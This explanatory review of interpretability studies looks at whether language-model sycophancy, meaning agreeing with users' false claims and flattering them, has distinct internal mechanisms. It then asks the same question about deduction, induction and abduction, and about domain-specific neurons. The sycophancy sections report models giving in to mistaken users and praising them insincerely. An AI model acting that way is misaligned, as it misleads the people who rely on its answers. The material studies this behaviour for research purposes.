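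That general factor is weak evidence that agreement and flattery have a common cause. The conversations came from chatbots that researchers had instructed either to agree with and flatter the user or to challenge them, so the two behaviors would have appeared together even if the underlying model produced them separately. The scale provides candidate categories, and testing them requires looking inside a model.

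### Two kinds of agreement, and praise

In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025), Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues did this for three behaviours. Suppose a user says, "I believe 18 − 12 = 5," and asks what the model thinks.

- In sycophantic agreement, the model repeats the user's claim although it is false, and answers 5.
- In genuine agreement, the model repeats a claim that is true. This would happen if the user had said 6 and the model answered 6.
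- In sycophantic praise, the model flatters the user, for instance with "You are brilliant", whether or not its answer is right.

To rule out ignorance, they kept only questions that the model answered correctly in at least 80% of 50 attempts when nobody suggested an answer. They also had the user claim to be a mathematics professor, so that praise for a simple subtraction could hardly be sincere.

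They computed a difference-in-means direction for each behaviour at every layer, using nine datasets of arithmetic and simple facts. In Qwen3-30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost parallel in layers 2 to 10, with a cosine of about 0.99. In those layers, the model's activations separated agreement from disagreement but barely separated true agreement from false. The cosine fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, then rose somewhat after layer 30. The praise direction was nearly perpendicular to both at every layer, with cosines below 0.2. Four other models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

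Steering could also change each behaviour separately. The table gives the average change in the target behaviour across all layers, in percentage points. The largest change in either of the other two behaviours is in brackets.

| Model | Steering sycophantic agreement | Steering genuine agreement | Steering praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 16.6 (1.0) | 8.7 (0.4) | 9.3 (0.4) |
| Qwen3-4B | 10.4 (1.5) | 4.1 (0.2) | 3.9 (0.0) |
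| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.1 (0.6) | 7.6 (2.2) | 38.8 (7.9) |

The effects were smaller on harder material. On questions about popular misconceptions, Qwen3-30B agreed with the user's misinformation 49.8% of the time. Steering against sycophantic agreement lowered that rate by 4.5 points and genuine agreement by 0.2 points. In conversations where a user kept pressing a false assumption, steering towards sycophantic agreement made the model give in about a quarter of a turn earlier. The genuine-agreement direction had almost no effect on when it gave in.

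Praise therefore looks separate from agreement, though the test of praise was narrow. Vennemeyer and colleagues had the model complete "you are" with an adjective, so the praise direction may only make descriptions of people more positive.

### Agreement plus truth

The separation of the two kinds of agreement is harder to interpret because they differ, by definition, in whether the user's claim is true. A model with a general signal for agreement and another for truth would separate them without any mechanism specific to sycophancy.

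Suppose the activation after a reply is

h = μ + a g + t r

Here g is the agreement signal and r is the truth signal. The number a is 1 if the reply agrees with the user and −1 if it disagrees, and t is 1 if the reply is true and −1 if it is false. Genuine agreement then averages μ + g + r and sycophantic agreement averages μ + g − r. If all four combinations of a and t are equally common, the difference-in-means directions for the two behaviours lie along g + r and g − r. When g and r are perpendicular, the cosine between these directions is

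cos = (|g|² − |r|²) / (|g|² + |r|²)

The cosine between the two kinds of agreement is 0.99 if the truth signal is 7% as long as the agreement signal, and 0.07 if it is 93% as long. So the cosine would fall across layers, just as it does in Qwen3-30B, if the model represented agreement in its early layers and truth somewhat later.

This account also predicts the selective steering. Adding g − r pushes the model towards both agreement and falsehood. Both pushes favour the user's answer when the user is wrong, so sycophantic agreement increases, but they roughly cancel when the user is right, so genuine agreement hardly changes. Vennemeyer and colleagues also deleted the directions for one behaviour and found that the others remained detectable in later layers. The two-signal account predicts this too, because deleting g − r leaves g + r intact once the two are perpendicular.

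The experiments rule out a single overactive tendency to agree, one of the hypotheses Vennemeyer and colleagues tested. But the experiments don't show that sycophantic agreement has its own mechanism, and Vennemeyer and colleagues describe its relation to honesty and deception as an open question.

An experimenter could decide between the accounts by steering the model on questions where the user offers no answer. If the sycophantic direction includes a general push towards falsehood, adding it should make the model get 18 − 12 wrong even when the user only asks for the result. If the direction only makes the model give in to users, adding it should have no effect on such questions. A second test uses disagreement. On the two-signal account, genuine agreement minus sycophantic agreement equals 2r, and so does correct disagreement minus incorrect disagreement. If the two differences don't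 match, sycophantic agreement involves something beyond the two signals.

### Evidence for a shared truth signal

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, looked for the attention heads that react most strongly when a user's opinion is wrong, and separately for those that react most strongly to a false statement that nobody endorses. In Gemma-2-2B, 13 of the top 15 heads were the same, and across 12 models the median overlap was 67%. Some overlap is unsurprising, because both comparisons contrast a true claim with a false one. Silencing the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B was more informative. Sycophancy rose from 28% to 81%, while accuracy at judging facts stayed at about 70%. The model seems to need these heads to resist a mistaken user, which would make sense if they carried a signal that the claim is wrong. But it can evidently judge facts without them, so they can't be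 its only means of telling true claims from false ones.

Other findings fit the two-signal account less well. If both signals are equally strong, the direction for sycophantic agreement should have a cosine of about 0.7 with the direction for falsehood. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) found limited overlap between the sycophancy direction and known directions for truthfulness in small models that abandon a correct answer when the user doubts it. Truth probes trained on ordinary statements, as discussed above, also barely distinguish an answer that a model has changed to please an expert from one that it has kept. The truth signal may therefore take a different form when a user applies pressure, which would make it less general than the two-signal account assumes.

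### Giving in to a user and learning from one

Vennemeyer's study tests for prior knowledge, so "genuine agreement" there means that the model already had the same answer as the user. The model would have answered 6 whatever the user said, whereas sycophantic agreement requires the user's claim to change the answer. A closer comparison would use cases where the model is wrong and accepts the user's correct answer.

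Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that revising an answer in response to new information is a useful process, and that false agreement occurs when a model gives too much weight to a user's bare assertion. In Llama-3.1-8B, they found 1,000 weights that supported agreement with mistaken users and set them to zero. On new questions, this reduced how often the model gave in to wrong suggestions and unfounded doubts from 57.4% to 37.5%. Zeroing random weights of similar size made no difference.

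Users who were right also influenced the pruned model less. When the model started with a wrong answer and the user supplied the correct one, the log-odds of the correct answer rose by 2.95, compared with 5.91 before pruning. Correct answers from experts and textbooks lost about as much influence. Shapira and colleagues then selected weights again, using only claims from reliable sources. About a third of these 1,000 weights were also in the first selection, compared with about 1% when they selected weights for factual recall.

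When agreement changes the answer, sycophancy partly overlaps with taking someone's word for something. The overlap is smaller than the 70 to 85% of weights recovered by repeating the original selection with new examples. A model might have a common mechanism for accepting claims and other components that respond specifically to users.

The pruning had no consistent effect on excessively positive feedback or emotional validation. For Llama, the average measure of positive feedback was 49.4% before pruning and 49.9% after. This supports the view that agreement and flattery are separate, with evidence from a different method and from behaviour closer to real use than completing "you are".

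### Agreement about facts and about opinions

False agreement might divide further. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn separate factual from opinion sycophancy in a July 2026 workshop paper, *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*. In the factual case, the model corrects a false claim, then says the user was right after the user objects. In the opinion case, it starts neutral and ends up endorsing the user's view.

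They compared two ways of learning a representation. One was a probe trained to classify replies as sycophantic or not, and the other was a difference-in-means direction for steering. They learned each from one subtype and tested it on the other. The methods agreed with each other, but the models didn't:

| | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Factual probe, AUROC on facts and on opinions | 0.98 and 0.91 | 0.91 and 0.61 |
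| Opinion probe, AUROC on opinions and on facts | 0.93 and 0.87 | 0.92 and 0.70 |
| Range of factual sycophancy when steered with the factual and the opinion direction | 68 and 64 points | 22 and 11 points |
| Range of opinion sycophancy when steered with the opinion and the factual direction | 80 and 82 points | 59 and 19 points |
| Cosine between the two steering directions | 0.84 | −0.11 |

Gemma seems to use much the same representation for opinion sycophancy and factual sycophancy, whereas Llama's representations of the two are largely distinct. Steering Llama with a separate direction for each reduced opinion sycophancy to 7% and factual sycophancy to 9%, compared with 14% and 11% with one combined direction.

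The similarity in Gemma may come partly from wording. A classifier that used only the words of Gemma's replies scored 0.97 on facts and 0.91 on opinions, almost as high as the probes. When Gemma gives in, it tends to write something like "You are absolutely right to challenge me", and a probe that detects this kind of apology would work on both subtypes. The steering results are harder to explain this way, although another language model judged the steered replies by their wording too. In Llama, the factual direction had a fairly weak effect even on factual sycophancy, so its failure to transfer is weaker evidence of a difference than the drop in the probes' scores.

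### Modes named after personality traits

People distinguish sycophants by their motives as well as by what they do. One person may agree out of warmth, another to win favour and a third to avoid a fight. *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits* (2025) proposed that sycophancy in models is a combination of directions for human personality traits. The traits came from HEXACO, a psychological framework with six broad dimensions, including agreeableness and honesty-humility.

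*Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) developed this into three modes. The "passive affiliative" mode combines gentleness, flexibility and dependence with low prudence. "Strategic ingratiation" combines flexibility and liveliness with low sincerity, and the "defensive conflict-avoidant" mode combines flexibility and anxiety with low prudence. Jain and colleagues tested Gemma-2-9B on 948 situations involving social pressure, each with a prompt for one of the modes or a neutral prompt. From layer 14 onwards, probes identified the mode perfectly, but a language model that judged the replies from their text was right only about 58% of the time.

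Perfect classification is expected here, because the prompts described different characters and a probe could have relied on those descriptions. Jain and colleagues also removed these prompts and used only the situation to create pressure, and probes still reached 96.7%. But the situations differed too, and they acknowledge that the probes may reflect regularities in how the situations were worded.

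The causal evidence fits a common mechanism better than separate ones. The three modes shared a dominant direction and most of their attention heads. Deleting the directions identified for a mode caused less than 7% of the disruption caused by deleting the whole layer. Jain and colleagues didn't test whether steering could turn one mode into another, and they describe the trait names as convenient labels. The evidence that the three modes are distinct is therefore much weaker than the evidence that agreement and praise are.

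Someone who agrees with a person only to win favour has no reason to agree when that person won't find out. Shapira and colleagues tested this on four frontier models, telling them either that the user would see the answer or that only an independent grader would. The user's false claim shifted the answers by a similar amount in both conditions, which counts against approval-seeking as the explanation for factual sycophancy in those models. The same test would be useful for Jain's modes, because flattery meant to win favour should decrease when the user can't read it.

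## Deduction, induction and abduction: whether kinds of inference are kinds of processing

People also sort reasoning into kinds. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce distinguished deduction, induction and abduction, and at first explained them as three ways of arranging the same sentences. Abe, Ando and colleagues (2026), in *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models*, use an example about white things in a bag. Each kind of inference reaches one of the three sentences from the other two:

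| Kind | Starting points | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | All things that were in the bag are white. These balls were in the bag. | These balls are white. |
| Induction | These balls were in the bag. These balls are white. | All things that were in the bag are white. |
| Abduction | All things that were in the bag are white. These balls are white. | These balls were in the bag. |

Only deduction guarantees its conclusion. Someone who draws several white balls from a bag may infer by induction that all the balls in it are white, but one still inside may be black. Someone who finds white balls near a bag known to hold only white balls may infer by abduction that they came from it, but they may have come from somewhere else. If these three kinds of inference correspond to three mechanisms in a language model, researchers should be able to damage or strengthen one without affecting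 the others.

### Doubts about the division

Abduction is normally considered one of three major types of inference, alongside deduction and induction (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy), but philosophers disagree about its borders. *Wiring the 'Why'* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of abduction in language models, cites Stathis Psillos (2000) for the doubt that there are any "absolute, Platonic ideals of abduction and induction", or that the two are distinct modes of reasoning at all. Abduction and induction both go beyond what the premises contain, and new information can overturn the conclusions of either. Gilbert Harman argued in 1965 that simple generalisation is a special case of inferring the best explanation. On this view, if all the balls we saw from a bag were white, we conclude that everything in the bag was white because that best explains what we saw.

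The Commens Encyclopedia, a reference work on Peirce, makes a case against treating abduction as a distinct kind of inference. On this view, choosing a hypothesis is a practical inference that is deductively valid if correct, and thinking of the hypothesis is not an inference.

The word "abduction" also covers two activities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Abduction*, Peirce meant forming explanatory hypotheses, which deduction and induction then help to assess. A doctor does this when thinking of a rare disease that might explain a patient's symptoms. Modern philosophers usually mean assessing hypotheses and accepting the best one, as when a doctor picks the likeliest disease from a list.

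Psychologists have asked whether people use one process or two for deduction and induction. In 2010 Evan Heit and Caren Rotello had people judge either whether an argument's conclusion had to be true or whether it was plausible, using the same arguments for both questions. Logical validity mattered more to judgments of necessity, and similarity between premises and conclusion mattered more to judgments of plausibility. They took this as evidence of two processes. But in 2018 Rachel Stephens and colleagues reanalysed such results and found that one process could explain them. People could be judging every argument's strength on a single scale and setting a higher threshold for "necessary" than for "plausible". So there is no settled human result to compare models with.

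### Three vectors at right angles

Wang and Lei (2026), in *Knowledge Vector of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for a direction for each kind of reasoning. They used one dataset per kind:

- For deduction, the model read a paragraph of premises and decided whether a statement was true, false or uncertain. The premises didn't depend on knowledge of the world.
- For induction, it read several facts and wrote a general rule that fitted a template.
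- For abduction, it read two observations about an everyday situation and picked the more plausible of two explanations.

The model attempted each problem twice, once with a detailed prompt meant to bring out good reasoning and once with a plainer one. Wang and Lei kept the problems that it solved only with the detailed prompt. They averaged the activations over all the tokens the model wrote in each attempt. For each kind of reasoning, they then trained a probe to tell successful attempts from failed ones, and used its weights as the vector for that kind. The cosines between the three vectors were mostly close to zero, and Wang and Lei conclude that the kinds of reasoning probably rely on distinct mechanisms.

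They also steered each model with each vector on the dataset it came from. The scores before and after were:

| Model | Deduction | Induction | Abduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.95 → 55.22 | 26.36 → 27.13 | 32.27 → 39.19 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56.86 → 57.33 | 24.52 → 26.49 | 54.67 → 55.74 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 56.12 → 57.63 | 16.68 → 17.24 | 45.09 → 47.19 |

The deduction and abduction scores are percentages of correct answers. The induction score measures how closely the model's rule matches the wording of a reference rule, so a gain of 0.77 points doesn't mean the model found more correct rules.

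Llama's abduction score is oddly low. Random guessing between the two options would score 50%, but the model scored far below that before steering and remained below it afterwards. Salimi and colleagues got 64.2% from the same model on the same benchmark with their own prompt. Unfinished replies shouldn't explain the low score, because Wang and Lei excluded replies that contained no answer. The cause may be their prompt or the way they extracted answers, in which case the vector might be correcting that problem instead of improving the reasoning.

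The gain is also fragile. The table's figures come from runs in which the model always picked its most probable next token. When Wang and Lei instead averaged over five sampled replies, steering raised Llama's abduction score only from 39.01 to 39.10 and its deduction score from 47.45 to 49.90. They didn't compare their steering vectors with random vectors of the same length.

### What a cosine near zero can show

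As noted earlier, random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the number in Llama-3.1-8B, are nearly perpendicular. To work out how nearly, turn the space so that one direction lies along the first axis. Its cosine with a random direction u of length 1 is then just u's first coordinate, u₁. The squares of all the coordinates add up to 1:

u₁² + u₂² + … + u₄₀₉₆² = 1

All coordinates of a random direction have the same distribution, so u₁² averages 1/4,096. The cosine averages 0, so its standard deviation is √(1/4,096) = 1/64, or about 0.016. About 95% of random pairs have a cosine between −0.03 and 0.03.

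Values near zero are what Wang and Lei would have found if the three kinds of reasoning had nothing in common. But they would also have found them if the vectors consisted mostly of noise, and there is some reason to suspect this. The induction dataset has 438 training problems, each of which gives at most one success and one failure, so the probe had at most 876 points in a space of 4,096 dimensions. A great many different directions will separate so few points perfectly. Two probes trained on separate halves of the induction problems might have a low cosine with each other, and Wang and Lei don't report that comparison. (The Mahalanobis cosine would be more informative here, as it was for truth probes.)

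Even without noise, perpendicular vectors can have the same useful effect. The three edges that meet in the corner of a cubic room are at right angles to one another, but each has a cosine of 1/√3, or about 0.58, with the diagonal to the opposite corner. If the diagonal represents careful reasoning in general, moving the model along any edge also moves it towards careful reasoning.

Some of Wang and Lei's results suggest that the vectors share an effect. They steered Llama with each vector on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, where it scored 76.26% without steering. The deduction vector raised this to 78.31%, the induction vector to 77.75% and the abduction vector to 78.24%. These problems involve little choosing between explanations, but the abduction vector helped almost as much as the deduction vector. A vector for formal reasoning, or just for working through a problem, would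 produce the same pattern. Wang and Lei didn't test any of the vectors on the datasets for the other kinds of inference, which would have been the obvious check.

The prompts may explain this general effect. For deduction, the detailed prompt, but not the plain one, included an instruction to give brief reasoning before the answer. The deduction vector may therefore partly represent whether the model writes out its reasoning, in which case steering along it would help with most multi-step problems.

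Another problem is that the datasets differ in subject matter and answer format as well as in the kind of inference. Every deduction problem uses propositional logic and has three possible verdicts, every induction problem ends in a written rule, and every abduction problem is a choice between hypotheses A and B about daily life. Wang and Lei found that the deduction vector made "therefore" and "since" more probable, the induction vector made statements about whole categories more probable, and the abduction vector did the same for "more plausible". They take these as signs that the vectors capture the different kinds of reasoning. But the abduction prompts asked which hypothesis "more plausibly explains the observations", so the abduction vector could favour "more plausible" because it tracks the task's vocabulary.

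Wang and Lei then trained a second set of vectors to share information. They added one term to the training objective that rewards higher cosine similarity between the vectors, and another that keeps each vector close to sparse autoencoder features specific to its kind of inference. On Llama, the new vectors raised the scores further, to 56.46 for deduction, 27.55 for induction and 40.95 for abduction. Gains from sharing on all three would be surprising if the kinds of inference used unrelated mechanisms.

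When Wang and Lei kept the sharing term but dropped the constraint that kept the three kinds of inference apart, deduction and abduction scored 51.88 and 38.86, both lower than with the original vectors. Induction alone improved slightly, to 27.26. Sharing helped all three only in combination with that constraint, so the experiment doesn't clearly favour either one mechanism or three.

Comparing the autoencoder's features gives a different result for which kinds are most alike. Wang and Lei measured how much the strongest features on each dataset overlapped, on a scale where 1 means identical activity. Without steering, the overlap was 0.600 for deduction and induction, 0.474 for deduction and abduction, and 0.441 for induction and abduction. By the philosophers' criteria, induction and abduction should be the hardest pair to tell apart, but in Llama they were the least alike. That may only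 reflect a difference in the datasets' content, between stories of everyday life and lists of facts.

### Attention heads for deduction

Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026), in *Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits for Logical Reasoning*, searched for the attention heads that a model needs for deduction. Their problems consisted of facts and rules about letters. For example, A might be a fact, and a rule might say that D follows from A. After seeing a few solved examples, the model derived new facts one step at a time in a fixed notation. It gave most of the tokens it wrote a probability close to 1. The exceptions mostly came where it had to choose which known fact to use, whether to add another fact, or which rule to apply.

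For each decision, Nguyen and colleagues wrote pairs of prompts that differed in a fact or a rule, so that the correct choice differed too. Then, as in causal tracing, they ran the altered prompt with one head's original activations restored. A head's score is the average effect on the probability of the original choice t:

score = average of [P(t | altered prompt, head restored) − P(t | altered prompt)]

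For instance, if restoring a head raises the probability of the right rule from 20% to 50%, the head scores 0.3 on that pair. In Llama-3.1-8B, a single head averaged more than 0.3 for choosing the rule. Heads that read the facts and rules were mostly in earlier layers, and heads that made the decisions came later.

They then silenced the highest-scoring heads for all three decisions, about 3% of the total. The share of correct steps on the letter problems fell to nearly zero in all the models, far lower than when they silenced the same number of heads at random. The accuracy of one model, phi-4, fell to 44.6% on one established test of deduction and 29.2% on another, slightly below the 50% and 33% expected from guessing. The models still wrote in the right notation, so the heads do more than maintain the format.

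This is much stronger evidence of a mechanism than the vectors provide, because silencing the heads destroys the ability. But the heads aren't specific to deduction. Nguyen and colleagues also tested the models on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions about general knowledge. Silencing the heads for any one decision hurt performance about as much as silencing random heads, but silencing the heads for all the decisions hurt it substantially more. The researchers infer that models also use these heads to retrieve and apply knowledge.

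Nguyen and colleagues didn't silence the heads during induction or abduction, but there is a small hint of what they might find. In Llama-3.1-8B, they identified head 24 in layer 17 as handling several of the decisions. Wang and Lei list a head with the same label among those most active in inductive reasoning, and report that it also became prominent for deduction after they trained the vectors to share information. If both papers number the heads the same way, this head may serve a more general purpose, such as selecting the item in the text that meets a set of conditions. Both deduction and finding the hypothesis that fits an observation require this.

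Despite their name, "induction heads" have little to do with inductive reasoning, so they don't help show whether it is a distinct kind of processing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that they continue repeated patterns. Given the sequence A B C A B, an earlier head passes information about each token to the next position. The induction head uses this information to find the token that followed the first B, and the model predicts C. The head copies from one earlier case without forming a general rule.

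### The same sentences with a different question

Researchers haven't yet compared the three kinds of inference under equal conditions. Salimi and colleagues collected published accuracy figures from three studies and found medians of 79.96% for deduction, 42.5% for abduction and 28.8% for induction, but the figures come from different datasets. They call for controlled comparisons and say that hardly anyone has compared the internal mechanisms. Nobody has established which circuits distinguish abduction from deduction or induction, or whether a model performs abduction by reusing parts of the other two.

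The closest experiment compares deduction with judgments of fact. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, asked models whether syllogisms were valid and, separately, whether their conclusions were true. Like people, the models tended to accept invalid arguments for believable conclusions and reject valid arguments for unbelievable ones. When Qwen2.5-32B answered without writing out its reasoning, it recognised as valid all the valid arguments with true conclusions but only 61% of those with false conclusions, such as "some dogs are cats".

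In this model and one other, the directions for "valid" and "true" had cosine similarities of 0.48 to 0.64. The "valid" direction had similarities of −0.17 to 0.13 with directions from two control tasks, one about which of two categories is broader and one about harmful requests. Steering along the "valid" direction could also reverse the model's answer about truth, and vice versa. So two judgments that logicians separate had closely related directions when the subject matter was the same.

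This doesn't show that the models merge two kinds of inference, since checking whether dogs are canines is neither induction nor abduction. Bertolazzi and colleagues also took the activations just before the verdict, so the directions may partly represent giving a favourable answer, as with the axis Lu and colleagues found for "good" and "true". The control about harmful requests makes this less likely, because "harmless" is a favourable verdict too. The experiment does show how different the cosines can look when researchers keep the topic constant.

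Abe and colleagues have already written material for a direct comparison of deduction and abduction. They made 216 problems of each kind from the same terms, all with three possible answers. Some pairs of problems even have identical premises:

*All things that were in the bag are white. These balls are white.*

An experimenter can change the kind of inference by changing only the question, much as Heit and Rotello did with people. "These balls were in the bag" is correct if the question is what would explain the observation, but neither it nor its negation is correct if the question is what must follow.

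Testing induction requires a third kind of question. Sun and Saparov (2025), in *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, test induction and abduction in the same fictional worlds, with invented categories such as "wumpus" so that a model can't rely on facts about real animals. If Sally, Polly and Amy are wumpuses and all three are cute, the model should infer by induction that all wumpuses are cute. If all wumpuses are cute, hairy and slow, and Amy is cute, hairy and slow, it should infer by abduction that Amy is a wumpus. Deduction would be easy to add in the same world. Given that all wumpuses are cute and that Amy is a wumpus, the model should infer that Amy is cute.

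The missing experiment would combine these materials. Every problem would use the same invented words and offer three lettered answers, and the prompts would be similar in length and ask for the same amount of written reasoning. The experimenter would match the kinds of inference for difficulty, then compare correct with incorrect answers to the same prompt rather than a detailed prompt with a plain one.

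To deal with noise, the experimenter would train two vectors for each kind on separate halves of the problems. Call them d and d′ for deduction and a and a′ for abduction. The agreement between the two halves shows how high a cosine the noise allows, so a fairer measure of overlap is

cos(d, a) / √(cos(d, d′) × cos(a, a′))

Suppose the deduction vectors have a cosine of 0.25 with each other and the abduction vectors 0.36. The denominator is then √(0.25 × 0.36) = 0.3. If d and a have a cosine of 0.27, the corrected overlap is 0.9, and the two kinds are almost the same direction. If d and a have a cosine of 0.03, the corrected overlap is 0.1, and they are nearly separate. Without the correction, both cosines would seem low.

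Steering would be the more important test. The experimenter would apply each vector to all three kinds of problem, alongside random vectors of the same length, and would also turn off the attention heads for deduction while the model works on each kind. If the mechanisms are separate, each intervention should mainly affect the matching kind of problem. If every vector helps with every kind, the models probably have one general reasoning process that they use for all three. The models would have to be reasonably good at all three kinds, and most of those that Abe and colleagues tested were not. Given a few solved examples, GPT-4 got 96% of the deduction problems right but only 29% of the abduction problems. Llama-3-70B got 85% and 75%, and newer models may well do better.

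One of Sun and Saparov's tasks would be particularly informative because they classify it as both induction and abduction. When three wumpuses all belong to another category, the model has to infer that every wumpus does. If the vectors for the two kinds of inference are separate on the other problems, the experimenter could see whether this task activates one or both.

Abduction may also need to be split into thinking of a hypothesis and choosing one before researchers compare it with the other kinds of inference. Wang and Lei's dataset and Abe's problems both supply the candidate explanations, so they test only the choosing. In Salimi and colleagues' tests of medical diagnosis, GPT-5.4 put the correct disease among its top three in 98.7% of cases when it ranked a list of candidates, and in 63% when it had to name the diseases itself. A list would make the task easier even if the model used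 the same mechanism for both, so the gap doesn't prove that there are two. To find out, researchers could identify the attention heads that matter when a model ranks a list, then disable them while it names diseases without one.

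## Language and reasoning about numbers, people and objects

Neuroscientists, unlike Peirce, sort thinking by which parts of the brain become active. The resulting groups mostly follow subject matter: language, formal problems, other people's minds and physical objects. Someone might work out that 17 × 3 is 51, that Anna doesn't know her keys have moved, or that a glass on a tilted tray will slide. All three conclusions could be deductions, but brain scans suggest that they depend on different networks. A language model might divide its processing in the same way, even if it has no separate mechanism for deduction.

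### Four networks in the brain

Researchers find the language network by having people read sentences and lists of made-up words, then looking for areas that respond more to the sentences. *The language network responds robustly to sentences across tasks* found the same areas in each of its 52 participants, whatever task they did with the sentences. People can lose much of their language and still be able to do arithmetic. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) cites a 2005 study of patients with a severe loss of grammar who could still do sums with a nested structure.

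Arithmetic, logic puzzles and computer code engage the multiple demand network, a set of frontal and parietal areas that become more active as a task gets harder. Thinking about what other people believe or want engages the theory of mind network, which includes the area where the temporal and parietal lobes meet. In *Differential Tracking of Linguistic vs. Mental State Content in Naturalistic Stimuli*, activity in this network tracked silent films about characters' thoughts and feelings but only weakly tracked a factual text. Predicting how objects will move engages another set of parietal and frontal areas. According to *Precise functional connections*, these areas are more active during physical prediction than during other equally difficult tasks.

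Some of these divisions are less well established than others. *Distinct and shared neural resources* leaves open whether physical reasoning has its own neural resources or draws on general ones. *The Role of the Right Language Network and the Multiple‐Demand Network* reports some overlap between the brain maps for theory of mind and for word meaning. In 2025 Hope Kean and colleagues described a network for abstract formal reasoning that is separate from the multiple demand network, so logic and arithmetic may rely on different mechanisms in people too.

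### Forty-six tasks

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) looked for the same four domains in six language models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. Of their 46 tasks, eight were on grammar and word meaning, and 20 were on arithmetic, logic and code. Nine were about physical events, such as whether an object floats or sinks, and the other nine were about people's emotions, beliefs, goals, relationships and norms.

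Each task consists of minimal pairs, which are two nearly identical problems with different answers. One pair is "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =", with the answers 101 and 102. The experimenters wanted to know which neurons lead the model to answer 101 to the first problem. (A neuron here is a single unit inside a feed-forward block.) As in causal tracing, they could have copied one neuron's activation at a time from one problem to the other and watched the answer, but the largest model has about 2.5 million neurons. They used attribution patching, which estimates the effect of every neuron at once:

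score = (z_original − z_alternative) × slope

Here z is the neuron's activation on each problem, and the slope is how much the model's preference for 101 over 102 changes per unit change in z. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 for 86 + 15 and 1 for 86 + 16, and the slope is 0.2. Its score is 2 × 0.2 = 0.4, an estimate of how much its original activation adds to the preference for 101. Another neuron whose activation differs just as much between the two problems, but whose slope is zero, scores 0 because the change in its activation doesn't affect the answer.

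The estimate assumes that the effect is linear, and that assumption can be badly wrong. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) applied the method to connections between components and found that the estimates accounted for only 27% of the variation in the true effects. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that four components of GPT-2 produced 80% of the error. A list of top-scoring neurons may include some that the method greatly overrates, so the neurons on the list need direct testing.

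Han and colleagues kept the top 0.1% of neurons for each task. They measured the overlap between two tasks by dividing the number of neurons kept for both by the number kept for at least one. The average overlap was 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains.

For the direct test, they took the top neurons for one task and interfered with them while the model did another. If the second task was a sum, for example, these neurons received the activations they would have had for the alternative sum. This lowered accuracy by 25.9 percentage points on average when the two tasks were in the same domain and by 2.5 points when they weren't. The results varied a lot by domain:

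| Domain | Tasks | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Drop on tasks in the domain | Drop on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Physical | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

The separation is clearest for language and weakest for social reasoning, where the difference between the two drops wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.074). The overall averages make the domains look a little more unified than they are, because the 20 formal tasks supply 190 of the 290 same-domain pairs. If each domain counts equally, the average overlap falls to 11.4% and the average drop falls to 19.1 points.

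Han and colleagues also had an algorithm group the tasks by their overlap, without the domain labels. Its groups largely matched the four domains, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.78, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 means identical groupings. The researchers had set the number of groups to four, so the algorithm didn't find that number itself.

In another example, Qwen2.5-32B had to compare a rubber band left in a hot car with one kept at room temperature. When its language neurons were switched off, its grammar got worse but its physics stayed correct. Switching off its physical neurons instead led it to the wrong conclusions, though it still wrote fluently.

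### How much the domains share

If each task has a list of 2,000 top neurons, an overlap of 12.9% means that two lists share about 457 neurons, or 23% of each list. An overlap of 3.0% means they share about 117, or 6%. Two lists drawn at random would share about two. So most of the top neurons differ even between tasks in the same domain, but tasks in different domains still share far more neurons than expected by chance. A domain looks more like several mechanisms that share some parts than like a single mechanism.

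The contrast also depends on how many neurons the researchers count. With the top 5%, overlap was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% across them. Larger lists from the same pool would overlap more by chance alone, but the ablations show a similar change. In Qwen2.5-32B, interfering with the top 5% lowered accuracy by 43.0 points within a domain and 16.6 points across domains. The specialised neurons are a small group at the top of the ranking, and further down, the tasks increasingly depend on the same neurons.

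The drops are large partly because activations from the alternative problem push the model towards a particular wrong answer. When Han and colleagues instead set the neurons to their average values in Qwen2.5-32B, the drop within each domain shrank from 32.9 to 8.0 points for formal reasoning, from 14.9 to 1.8 for physical reasoning and from 5.6 to 1.9 for social reasoning. Damage across domains fell to less than a point, so the neurons still affected their own domain most. But the model could do nearly all of its physical and social tasks without any useful information from these neurons, which suggests that they influence the answer without being essential to it.

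### Vocabulary as a rival explanation

Tasks in one domain might share neurons because they share a vocabulary, whether or not they need the same reasoning. For example, physical problems mention charcoal and swimming pools, while social problems mention bosses and feelings. A shared format could have the same effect. Seven of the nine physical tasks use one template, which begins by asking for "the physical outcome" and gives two solved examples.

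In one of two controls, Han and colleagues ran the whole analysis on GPT-2, which did well on the language tasks but failed the others. GPT-2 separated language from everything else but hardly separated the three kinds of reasoning, so the data and the method don't automatically produce the four groups.

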